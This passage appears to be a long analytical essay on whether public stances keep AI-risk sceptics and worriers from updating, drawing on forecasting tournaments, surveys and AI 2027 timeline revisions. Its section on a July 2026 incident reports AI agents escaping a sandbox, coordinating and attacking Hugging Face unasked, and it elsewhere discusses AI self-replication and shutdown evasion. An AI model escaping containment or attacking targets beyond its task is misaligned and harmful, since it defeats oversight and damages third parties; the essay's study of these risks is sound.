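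Careful writers also have less to retract if they change their minds. In his October 2025 column *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama argued that even superintelligent machines might not produce explosive economic growth. Many poor cities, for instance, lack clean water because of politics and vested interests, not because nobody knows how to build a water system. This gives some reason to doubt that a hostile AI system could take over the world, since intelligence alone wouldn't let it overcome human resistance either. But Fukuyama didn't draw that conclusion. He didn't discuss extinction, and he said he was in no position to judge whether superintelligence was possible, so he could later warn of catastrophe without contradicting much of the column.

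Some writers find it embarrassing to agree with a political opponent about AI risk. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, published in The American Conservative in September 2026, a senior editor of the magazine makes an "embarrassing confession" that the liberal columnist Ezra Klein is right about the dangers of AI. The editor had long attacked Klein on other subjects, and many of the magazine's usual allies were dismissing such fears. This embarrassment comes from political loyalty, and the editor would have faced it even without having written about AI before.

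### The July 2026 incident

The sceptics who held their position had to explain the Hugging Face incident. Mounk summarised it in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer. OpenAI had given its agents problems to solve in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and coordinated with one another as they looked online for solutions. According to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that they had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

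The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the incident showed bad engineering. In an October interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the agents had done exactly what they were supposed to do, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable and said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. On this view, the agents used a security gap to carry out their task, with no wish to harm or escape from anyone, and the remedy is better security.

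This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the agents were malicious, but it is less effective against the usual argument for AI risk, which doesn't require malice. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio for their work on neural networks, put that argument to journalists in September. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton thinks AI systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that they might adopt subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. An agent that hacks a company to finish an exercise is also pursuing its assigned goal by means that nobody intended. LeCun and Hinton could describe the incident in almost the same words and still disagree about whether good engineers will be able to contain much more capable systems.

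How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on what they already thought of AI companies. A sceptic who considers the companies careless might have given an incident like this a 60% probability if advanced AI is going to cause a catastrophe and 40% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an estimate of 1% should rise to about 1.5%. If she had thought the companies careful, she might have kept the first probability at 60% but put the second at only 10%. The ratio would then be 6, and her estimate should rise to about 5.7%. LeCun's low opinion of the companies' security is therefore a legitimate reason for him to be unimpressed. It would be more convincing from someone who had voiced that opinion before July, because anyone could claim to hold it afterwards.

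Bad engineering isn't entirely reassuring either, because if companies are careless now, preventable accidents may continue as their systems become more capable. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun answered this concern in Seoul in October. He said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. Aviation became very safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. The comparison works as long as AI accidents stay small enough for people to learn from them, which people who publicly warn about AI risk doubt.

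David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, also blamed the developers. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from September 2026, he said that fear of AI was turning into a panic that politicians had an incentive to amplify in an election season. He thinks the risks are manageable and that companies must make their products safe. If a company can't control what it is building, he said, it should step aside for people who can. He also argued that China would race ahead if American companies paused.

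Sacks's point about China concerns what would happen after a pause, not how dangerous AI is, so someone could accept it and still think a catastrophe fairly likely. His case is also especially hard to interpret because he has political allies who oppose a slowdown, co-founded a venture capital firm and has invested in large technology companies. Even if his judgment were biased, nobody could tell whether his earlier statements, his loyalties or his investments were responsible.

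### Reasons for holding firm

LeCun has been consistent for years. In June 2023, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He has also called it "complete B.S." in the Wall Street Journal (Digital Watch, *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*), and has said that we should first build a system smarter than a house cat. A reversal would now embarrass him. But people also use strong words because they are sure, so his language doesn't show whether the prospect of embarrassment affects his judgment.

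LeCun's theory of AI explains his confidence. In Seoul, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He thinks AI lacks an adequate understanding of the physical world, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system that can predict what to do next. He expects progress to be gradual and spread over many fields, so he doesn't expect a superhuman machine to suddenly appear and take over. Capacity's *Don’t listen to CEOs* quotes his earlier argument, from May, that AI researchers have a long history of being too optimistic about when machines will overtake humans. He also thinks warnings do harm. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports him saying that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction.

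If this theory is right, most of what LLMs have achieved since 2023 is weak evidence about the danger, and LeCun is right not to have changed his position. The exception for mathematics and software is large, though, now that AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. These results count in the theory's favour if it allowed for the exception before they came in, but if its author added the exception afterwards, the theory has become harder to test.

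LeCun also has a business that depends on his theory. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that his new company, AMI Labs, works on models of the physical world, which he expects to displace LLMs from their dominant position. He worries more about large companies shaping regulation to keep out smaller competitors than about extinction. His company gives him a financial reason to oppose rules that favour the large LLM companies. But we would also expect someone who sincerely believes the theory to found a company on it.

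The label "sceptic" can be misleading, as it is for the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, didn't think they were right, but he accepted that Coxon was probably describing his colleagues' beliefs accurately and found it terrifying that people with such beliefs kept building the technology. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that in October Marcus predicted that AI would cause deaths and said that self-regulation was not enough.

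Marcus's main objection is that the argument for extinction doesn't explain how machines would cause the death of every human, even if they were superintelligent and trying to take over the world. He doesn't believe either is true yet, though he presumes machines will eventually be superintelligent. He thinks that people who warn of extinction underestimate humans' ability to fight back and know little about how wars work. He also argues that their warnings have made the danger worse, because each one leads investors to put billions more into AI companies. These views are compatible with expecting very serious disasters. Extinction is a much stronger claim than catastrophe, and someone can reject a prediction of extinction for 2030 without rejecting AI risk arguments in general.

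Marcus said openly that he was repeating arguments from a book review he had written a year earlier, and that they were still relevant. This isn't necessarily a sign of commitment to his earlier position, because the events of that year mostly concerned what AI systems can do and how they behave, and his objection was about what would happen after they turned against people. More capable machines would presumably make an attack more dangerous, so these events had some bearing on his objection, but they didn't supply the missing explanation of what would happen.

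Kaplan's scepticism doesn't depend on AI being weak either. Mounk notes that Kaplan has at times argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across the board. Yet Kaplan compares human extinction from AI to an alien invasion, which he can't rule out but sees no reason to worry about, and he blames science fiction for the fear. Bengio had thought the danger was far off because capable AI was far off, so progress in AI changed his mind. The same progress would do little to change Kaplan's, because he doesn't think capable AI is particularly dangerous.

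The psychologist Steven Pinker is another long-standing sceptic. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes his argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026). Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to humans to superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will eventually overtake people. He says Pinker has seemed to doubt at every stage since 2019 that AI would get more intelligent than it already was.

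If Alexander is right about the record, Pinker has repeatedly underestimated AI. But Alexander is an opponent and chose which statements to discuss, and the point about experiments could be correct even if Pinker's forecasts were poor. The letter is better evidence of what a sceptic can expect from opponents. Pinker had turned down a public debate because he thought it would be confrontational and a bad way to find the truth. Alexander wrote that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watching him squirm. This makes it more humiliating to concede Alexander's arguments, however good they are.

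The table gives one important reason behind each of four views and evidence that would count against it. The last column is drawn from the arguments of people who hold these views, not from conditions they have agreed to.

| Sceptic | A reason for the view | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Progress is gradual, and current AI doesn't understand the physical world well enough. | A sudden jump in ability across many fields, including physical tasks |
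| Marcus | Nobody has explained convincingly how AI would kill everyone. | A detailed explanation that experts on war and disasters find plausible |
| Sacks | Companies can manage the risks. | A serious loss of control at a company that had taken every sensible precaution |
| Pinker | Every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. | A system that outperforms people at nearly everything, including running experiments |

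The July incident doesn't clearly match anything in the last column. It comes closest to the evidence that would count against Sacks, but he and LeCun can reply that the precautions were poor. So if any of the four men barely changed his estimate after July 2026, the reason could be sound judgment, a settled theory that happens to be wrong, or a commitment effect.

Comparing the three Turing Award winners seems more promising, because they shared the prize and had much the same expertise. All three had reason to want neural networks to be good for the world. Hinton and Bengio nevertheless became alarmed, so a life's work in the field doesn't prevent someone from accepting that it is dangerous. LeCun didn't become alarmed. His strong public statements could explain this, but so could his different theory of how AI will develop, or his 12 years at Meta, a company that builds AI. With only three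 people and at least three differences between them, the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### Whose opinions we hear about

These people aren't a representative sample of sceptics. The press covers famous scientists who become alarmed or who call the alarm deluded, but not someone who quietly raises her estimate of the risk from 1% to 10% and stops giving interviews. We would expect silent changes like hers if public stances made people reluctant to speak, so we would learn most about the effect of reputation from the cases that are hardest to find.

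Sceptics who haven't said publicly what they now think can make the whole group look either too stubborn or too flexible, depending on how we count. Suppose 1,000 people have publicly dismissed AI risk and 300 of them now take it seriously, but only 30 have said so. If we assume that everyone else still holds their old opinion, we will conclude that 3% have changed their minds. If we count only recent public statements, we might find those 30 people and 20 others who told interviewers that they still dismiss the risk, and conclude that 60% have changed their minds. The true figure is 30%, and we could find it only by asking all 1,000 people privately.

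## Is public commitment what keeps experts divided over AI risk?

If fear of embarrassment keeps sceptics from changing their minds, they should change them more easily when outsiders can't find out what they said. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice had sceptics and worried experts argue about AI risk for weeks or months. It published the second study without the participants' names. Philip Tetlock, who catalogued the excuses experts make for failed forecasts, co-wrote both reports.

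### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts. They worked in teams on dozens of questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and could win prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A correct forecast of extinction in 2100 can't be rewarded, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say, according to Hadshar's summary, written with the institute.

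By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Morris, also writing with the institute, says it had expected discussion to bring the two sides together, but they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start.

McCluskey (2023), a participant, gives some reasons not to read too much into this in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. He recalls that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, and that he couldn't get many superforecasters to look closely at why he disagreed with them. He thought the scoring might reward groupthink. About three times as many superforecasters as AI experts answered the extinction question, which he suspected put mild pressure on the experts. He notes that the superforecasters became more sceptical during the discussions, so any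 convergence came from the experts. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had hardly met the arguments before and didn't have enough time to absorb them.

### Eight weeks of paired discussion

The institute designed its next study partly to answer such complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants spent April and May 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Participants in both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting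 at least a million years.

The organisers paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their estimates the most.

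| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates didn't move in any clear direction, since their median rose while their mean fell. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. The median concerned participant's odds were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 210 times at the end.

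People can apparently go on disagreeing without a public stance to defend. A sceptic who had come to believe in a 5% risk could have said so, and readers of the report would have seen only an alias. Rosenberg and colleagues also converted all quotations to American spelling so that nobody could guess who had written them. Superforecasters earn their standing by being accurate, which should make them more willing than most people to drop a bad forecast. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the continued disagreement either, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

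#### Why an unbiased sceptic might not move

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should expect to stay close to that figure, however open-minded she is. If her estimates are consistent, today's estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. She can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average.

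Resolving the cruxes seemed unlikely to bring participants much closer together either. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

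#### What the study can't rule out

Readers of the study saw only aliases, but other things might still have made participants stick to a position. The sceptics had already recorded an estimate and written out their reasons in the tournament, and the institute chose them partly because those reasons were good. In the pea experiment, writing down a number was enough to make students neglect a useful hint. The organisers also put each participant in a camp and asked them to keep explaining its view, much as the debaters had to keep arguing their assigned side. Finally, the participants met one another on video.

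More importantly, nobody compared these participants with similar people whose estimates would be published under their own names. A public stance might have made them even more stubborn, but the median sceptic's estimate moved so little that it could hardly have moved less. Because the report doesn't identify the participants, readers also can't tell which of them had already taken a public stance elsewhere.

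Experts can change their minds after publishing a position, and they can also be inflexible about views they have kept private. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields who had worked with an intellectual opponent, asking whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These answers are self-reported, and scholars who agree to work with an opponent are probably more open-minded than most.

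### What has happened since

Both studies predate most of the evidence that experts now have. Alexander reports that the institute called back a few tournament forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and that they mostly kept their views. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

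These results should make us trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but they are weaker evidence about the danger. In the 2023 study, both groups already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. After the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% even if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070, while experts put it at 6%. The institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't use the scores to decide which group to believe about extinction.

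A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who predicted AI's effect on society by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again nine months later. They used a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

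The group that had expected less from AI therefore moved further, and the gap between the groups halved. Its members changed their answers even though the researchers had their earlier ones on record. But the scale measures importance, not danger, and someone could expect AI to matter as much as agriculture and welcome that.

The panel's next round, in May and June 2026, did ask about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The tournament's AI experts had said 12% in 2022, without any assumption about speed. We can't tell from this whether experts have become less worried, because the institute asked different people a different question.

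Superforecasters in the same round weren't sceptical about every kind of harm. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% among experts. The two groups may differ mainly over how far a disaster would spread before people stopped it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts explains only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so the divide isn't simply between two confident camps.

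### What anonymous surveys find

If many sceptics were privately alarmed but keeping quiet, anonymous surveys should reveal it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics, without collecting personal information. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to about 121%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

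Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that the warnings were exaggerated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might become uncontrollable, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The answers were anonymous and couldn't affect anyone's standing, so the divide can't be due only to people keeping quiet about their real views. Distorted judgment could still contribute, since anonymity doesn't remove it.

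Field suspects that some sceptics have not encountered the arguments. About 63% of respondents had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", which refers to the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and gather resources. Around 58% knew as little about "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Respondents who knew these terms were less likely to hold the tool view.

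But the connection is weak. The strongest correlation Field reports between knowing a term and holding one of these beliefs is −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. And many respondents may know the idea without its name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI. Field also had respondents read one of four short articles, three of which warned about the future of technology. None of the articles clearly changed their minds, but reading for under five minutes is a modest test.

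Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and the sample included ten or so safety researchers. A much larger survey found less concern about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in mid-2024 what one thing most worried them about AI. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, and only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%.

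This doesn't conflict with Field's 78%, because a researcher could think that extinction deserves attention, put its probability at 5% and still worry most about criminals using AI next year. O'Donovan and colleagues object to earlier surveys that asked researchers for the probability of extinction, because such questions treat them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their own question avoids that problem, but it doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

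### Six explanations and what they predict

Several things besides a public stance could keep experts divided over AI risk. These explanations are easier to distinguish by their predictions than by how plausible they sound.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Different priors | The same evidence multiplies both sides' odds by the same amount, and the gap remains even in private. |
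| Different theories of how AI works | The two sides disagree about what an event means, and people with the same theory respond alike whether or not they have spoken publicly. |
| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Sceptics become more worried once they have studied the arguments. |
| Money | Opinions shift when people change employers or sell their shares. |
| Group loyalty | People change their minds when their colleagues do, whatever the evidence. |
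| Public stance | People who have spoken out respond less than equally doubtful people who haven't, even if everything else about them is the same. |

Rosenberg and colleagues found signs that the two groups had different priors. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrived, less intelligent ones often died out. The tournament's results on climate technology also fit this explanation, since the superforecasters expected cheap green hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture to arrive more slowly than the experts did, and were closer to the truth. Their caution seems to be a general habit that helped their forecasts on hydrogen but hurt those on AI.

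The tool and agent clusters suggest that experts hold different theories of AI. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will see a system that evades a shutdown as a faulty product, while someone who thinks of it as an agent will see an early sign of what more capable systems might do. In the 2023 study, the sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more.

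Unfamiliarity with the case for AI risk does not explain the 2023 study's results well. The sceptics read that case, and most of them questioned experts from organisations including DeepMind, but they still did not change their views. Unfamiliarity may better explain the scepticism of the many researchers who have never spent 80 hours on the subject.

Field's results are consistent with the money explanation but don't establish it. Industry respondents averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Industry researchers benefit if AI seems safe, and safety researchers benefit if the danger seems worth studying. But the gap could also arise because people who already think the danger is serious are more likely to become safety researchers, and there were only 18 industry respondents.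 O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology they are assessing, which would include people on both sides.

As for loyalty, participants in the 2023 study said that their own peers changing their minds would be one of the things that most affected their estimates. They could be deferring to friends. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take their peers' change of mind as a sign of important new information, but admit they can't yet separate the two explanations.

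### Motives that explain everything

People can explain almost any result with a story about motives. If a sceptic of AI risk holds firm, they can say she is protecting her reputation, and if she changes her mind, they can say she is joining the fashionable side. Similarly, they can say that a safety researcher who holds firm is protecting his funding, and that one who lowers his risk estimate wants to look moderate. When a story fits two opposite results equally well, neither result is evidence for it.

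Embarrassment can explain the tournament's stalemate in two opposite ways. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because they were forecasting the distant future, where events were unlikely to embarrass them. The claim about public stances is instead that people reason badly because they are too afraid of embarrassment.

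Expecting to be caught out later may make people careful, while having to admit an old mistake may make them stubborn. But choosing between these effects after seeing the result doesn't explain it. Karger and colleagues do offer some evidence for the first effect. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where events would soon check them. However, people who simply believed that the danger was decades away would have made the same forecasts.

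The remedy is to say in advance what result would count against the explanation. The claim about public stances can be tested this way because it predicts that people who have spoken out will respond differently to the same evidence than people who haven't. If both groups respond equally, the claim is wrong or the effect is too small to matter.

### A test that could isolate the effect

Researchers could recruit experts who agree that their estimates may be published, and record each person's estimate and reasons. They would then publish the estimates of a randomly chosen half, with names and dates. After important new evidence appeared, they would ask everyone again, with half of each group answering anonymously and half for publication. Because the groups were chosen at random, none of the rival explanations could account for a consistent difference between them.

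Suppose everyone started at 1% and the averages afterwards were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| First estimate | Second answer anonymous | Second answer under own name |
|---|---|---|
| Kept private | 4% | 3% |
| Published | 3% | 1% |

In the anonymous column, the average estimate rose to only 3% among people whose first estimate was public, compared with 4% among the others. They had nothing to gain by hiding their opinion, so their private judgment must have changed less. This would be distortion, or avoidance if they had also read less about the new evidence. In the top row, people had no earlier public estimate to contradict, but answering by name still lowered the average by one point, which is the effect of Price's reputation trap. In the bottom row, answering by name lowered it by two points, and the extra point would be silence caused by the earlier public estimate.

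The researchers should include experts who start with high estimates of AI risk, and evidence both for and against that risk. If published experts responded less to all evidence, that would show a general commitment effect, but if they resisted only unwelcome evidence, motivated reasoning would be the better explanation.

The test would need roughly 480 experts in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, if publishing an estimate had about the same effect as arguing an assigned side had on the debaters (0.18 standard deviations). With 11 in each group, as in the 2023 study, it could reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. O'Donovan and colleagues reached more than enough researchers, so a large enough sample may be feasible.

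An easier way to check whether experts are hiding their views would be to ask them what their colleagues privately think. A reader commenting on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that researchers often use such questions to get more honest answers. This wouldn't show whether public commitment had biased the views themselves, and the experts might be guessing about their colleagues.

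Even the full experiment would be milder than real life, because researchers can't ethically assign people to ridicule an idea for ten years. They could instead find experts who publicly dismissed AI risk on a known date, match them with equally doubtful experts who hadn't, and track how both groups' views change after the same events. This would study people with real reputations at stake, but those who speak out may also be more confident or hold a different theory of AI. The researchers would also need private estimates of the risk that everyone recorded before the events, because the experts Tetlock studied remembered their old forecasts as better than they were.

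Neither of the institute's two studies made these comparisons, nor did Field or O'Donovan and colleagues. The institute's expert panel may come closest to having the data. In May and June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, its members estimated how likely an AI catastrophe was. If the institute asked them again, it could check whether members who had already dismissed the danger in public changed their estimates less than equally doubtful members who had not.

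## Are people who warn of AI catastrophe biased in the same way?

Suppose the professor had told the newspaper in 2016 that AI would probably wipe out humanity, and in 2026 she found evidence that the danger was smaller than she had thought. She would have just as much explaining to do, because the signalling example works the same way whichever answer an expert gave first. Many public warners also work for organisations that exist because of the danger. Bengio and some other warners suspect themselves of bias.

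### Motives for alarm

On LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, a commenter who had researched cognitive biases for years wrote that the people most involved have "plenty of emotional reasons to believe in doom", including loyalty to the group and a desire to be proved right after taking a position. The commenter also felt a strong pull the other way. Most people who fear AI also love technology and think a safe superintelligence could save their families from disease and death, so they want to find a good argument for building it. The commenter concluded that motivated reasoning pushes harder in one direction, apparently towards dismissing the risk. That may be true, but a biased person on either side would probably think the other side was more biased.

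Meindertsma and Ivanov, who both warn about AI risk and published a conversation about its psychology, admit that it is easier to see the problems of people in the other camp. Their motives also vary widely within their own camp. Ivanov, a psychotherapist, finds AI safety work so much fun that he wouldn't swap it for any other job. Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, prefers his ordinary work with databases. He says he cried every few days for about two months after the danger began to feel real, so he would presumably be relieved to learn that he was wrong about it.

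Critics also point to money. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible, someone accused the founders of an AI company of motivated reasoning. A commenter responded that anyone could make the same accusation against people who warn of AI catastrophe. If the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low, the commenter wrote, donations would probably dry up and they would lose their jobs. The commenter wasn't claiming that MIRI's leaders were biased.

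Others replied that MIRI's leaders could earn as much elsewhere, and that people who build AI stand to make far more than people who warn about it. Yudkowsky said a donor had given him cryptocurrency, partly so he would feel freer to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress towards advanced AI, that making AI safe might be a separate problem. In the early 2020s he decided that technical safety research wouldn't finish in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public.

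These replies weaken the argument about money more than the argument about reputation, because someone with savings would still be embarrassed to retract a famous warning. Yudkowsky also moved towards greater alarm both times he changed his mission, so the changes show that he can abandon a plan, but not how he would respond to reassuring evidence.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

A better test is how people who warn of catastrophe respond when events go against them, and one group has left an unusually full record. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might automate AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

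For *AI 2027*'s authors, 2027 was the modal year, the single most likely one, but their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and the other 50% to later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, found the title very odd, since the authors' medians for an AI system that codes better than any human were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The authors had attached their names to a year they thought would probably prove too early. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, MIRI predicted a backlash against them and wished they had predicted it more visibly themselves.

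The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, lists Daniel Kokotajlo's and his co-author Eli Lifland's median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
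|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, both men moved their forecasts away from the year in their title, Kokotajlo by more than two years and Lifland by about four. We would expect people defending a public stance to keep their forecasts or explain the evidence away. Lifland's notes suggest a different influence. In 2021 he assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates, or had joined the field because they expected them. In mid-2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035, at least partly, he thinks, because he had been spending time with such people. He may have been learning from them or conforming.

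Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), they concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year's worth of predicted progress would take about 18 months. Averaging the same predictions another way would have given 75% or 84%, but they rejected that method as a worse indicator. People trying to protect their reputations would have been tempted to choose a higher figure.

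Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were a little more forgiving of their own errors in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admitted that their biggest error was their prediction of how much attention the public would pay to AI, then wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it. This resembles the "unfair test" excuse that Tetlock heard from political experts, though the survey may have been the wrong one. Kokotajlo also grew more confident because three forecasting methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so his existing opinion could have made them agree. He and his coauthors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased when choosing such inputs, and said they had tried not to look at the results first.

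#### How audiences reacted

Journalists treated the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. AI Futures Project complained that several outlets had compared the year it previously considered most likely with a figure from a new model that used Lifland's assumptions, not Kokotajlo's. This made the change look much bigger than it was. In an online discussion, someone asked Kokotajlo whether the scenario had honestly reflected his opinions when he published it. Forecasters who want to avoid such treatment could start giving vaguer dates.

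AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, moved its authors' median AGI forecasts about a year and a half earlier, back towards 2027, because AI was getting better at programming faster than they had expected. That same month, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that they had moved their forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032.

#### Back to 2027

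In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in earlier years and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace its human researchers with AI, unless someone deliberately slows development.

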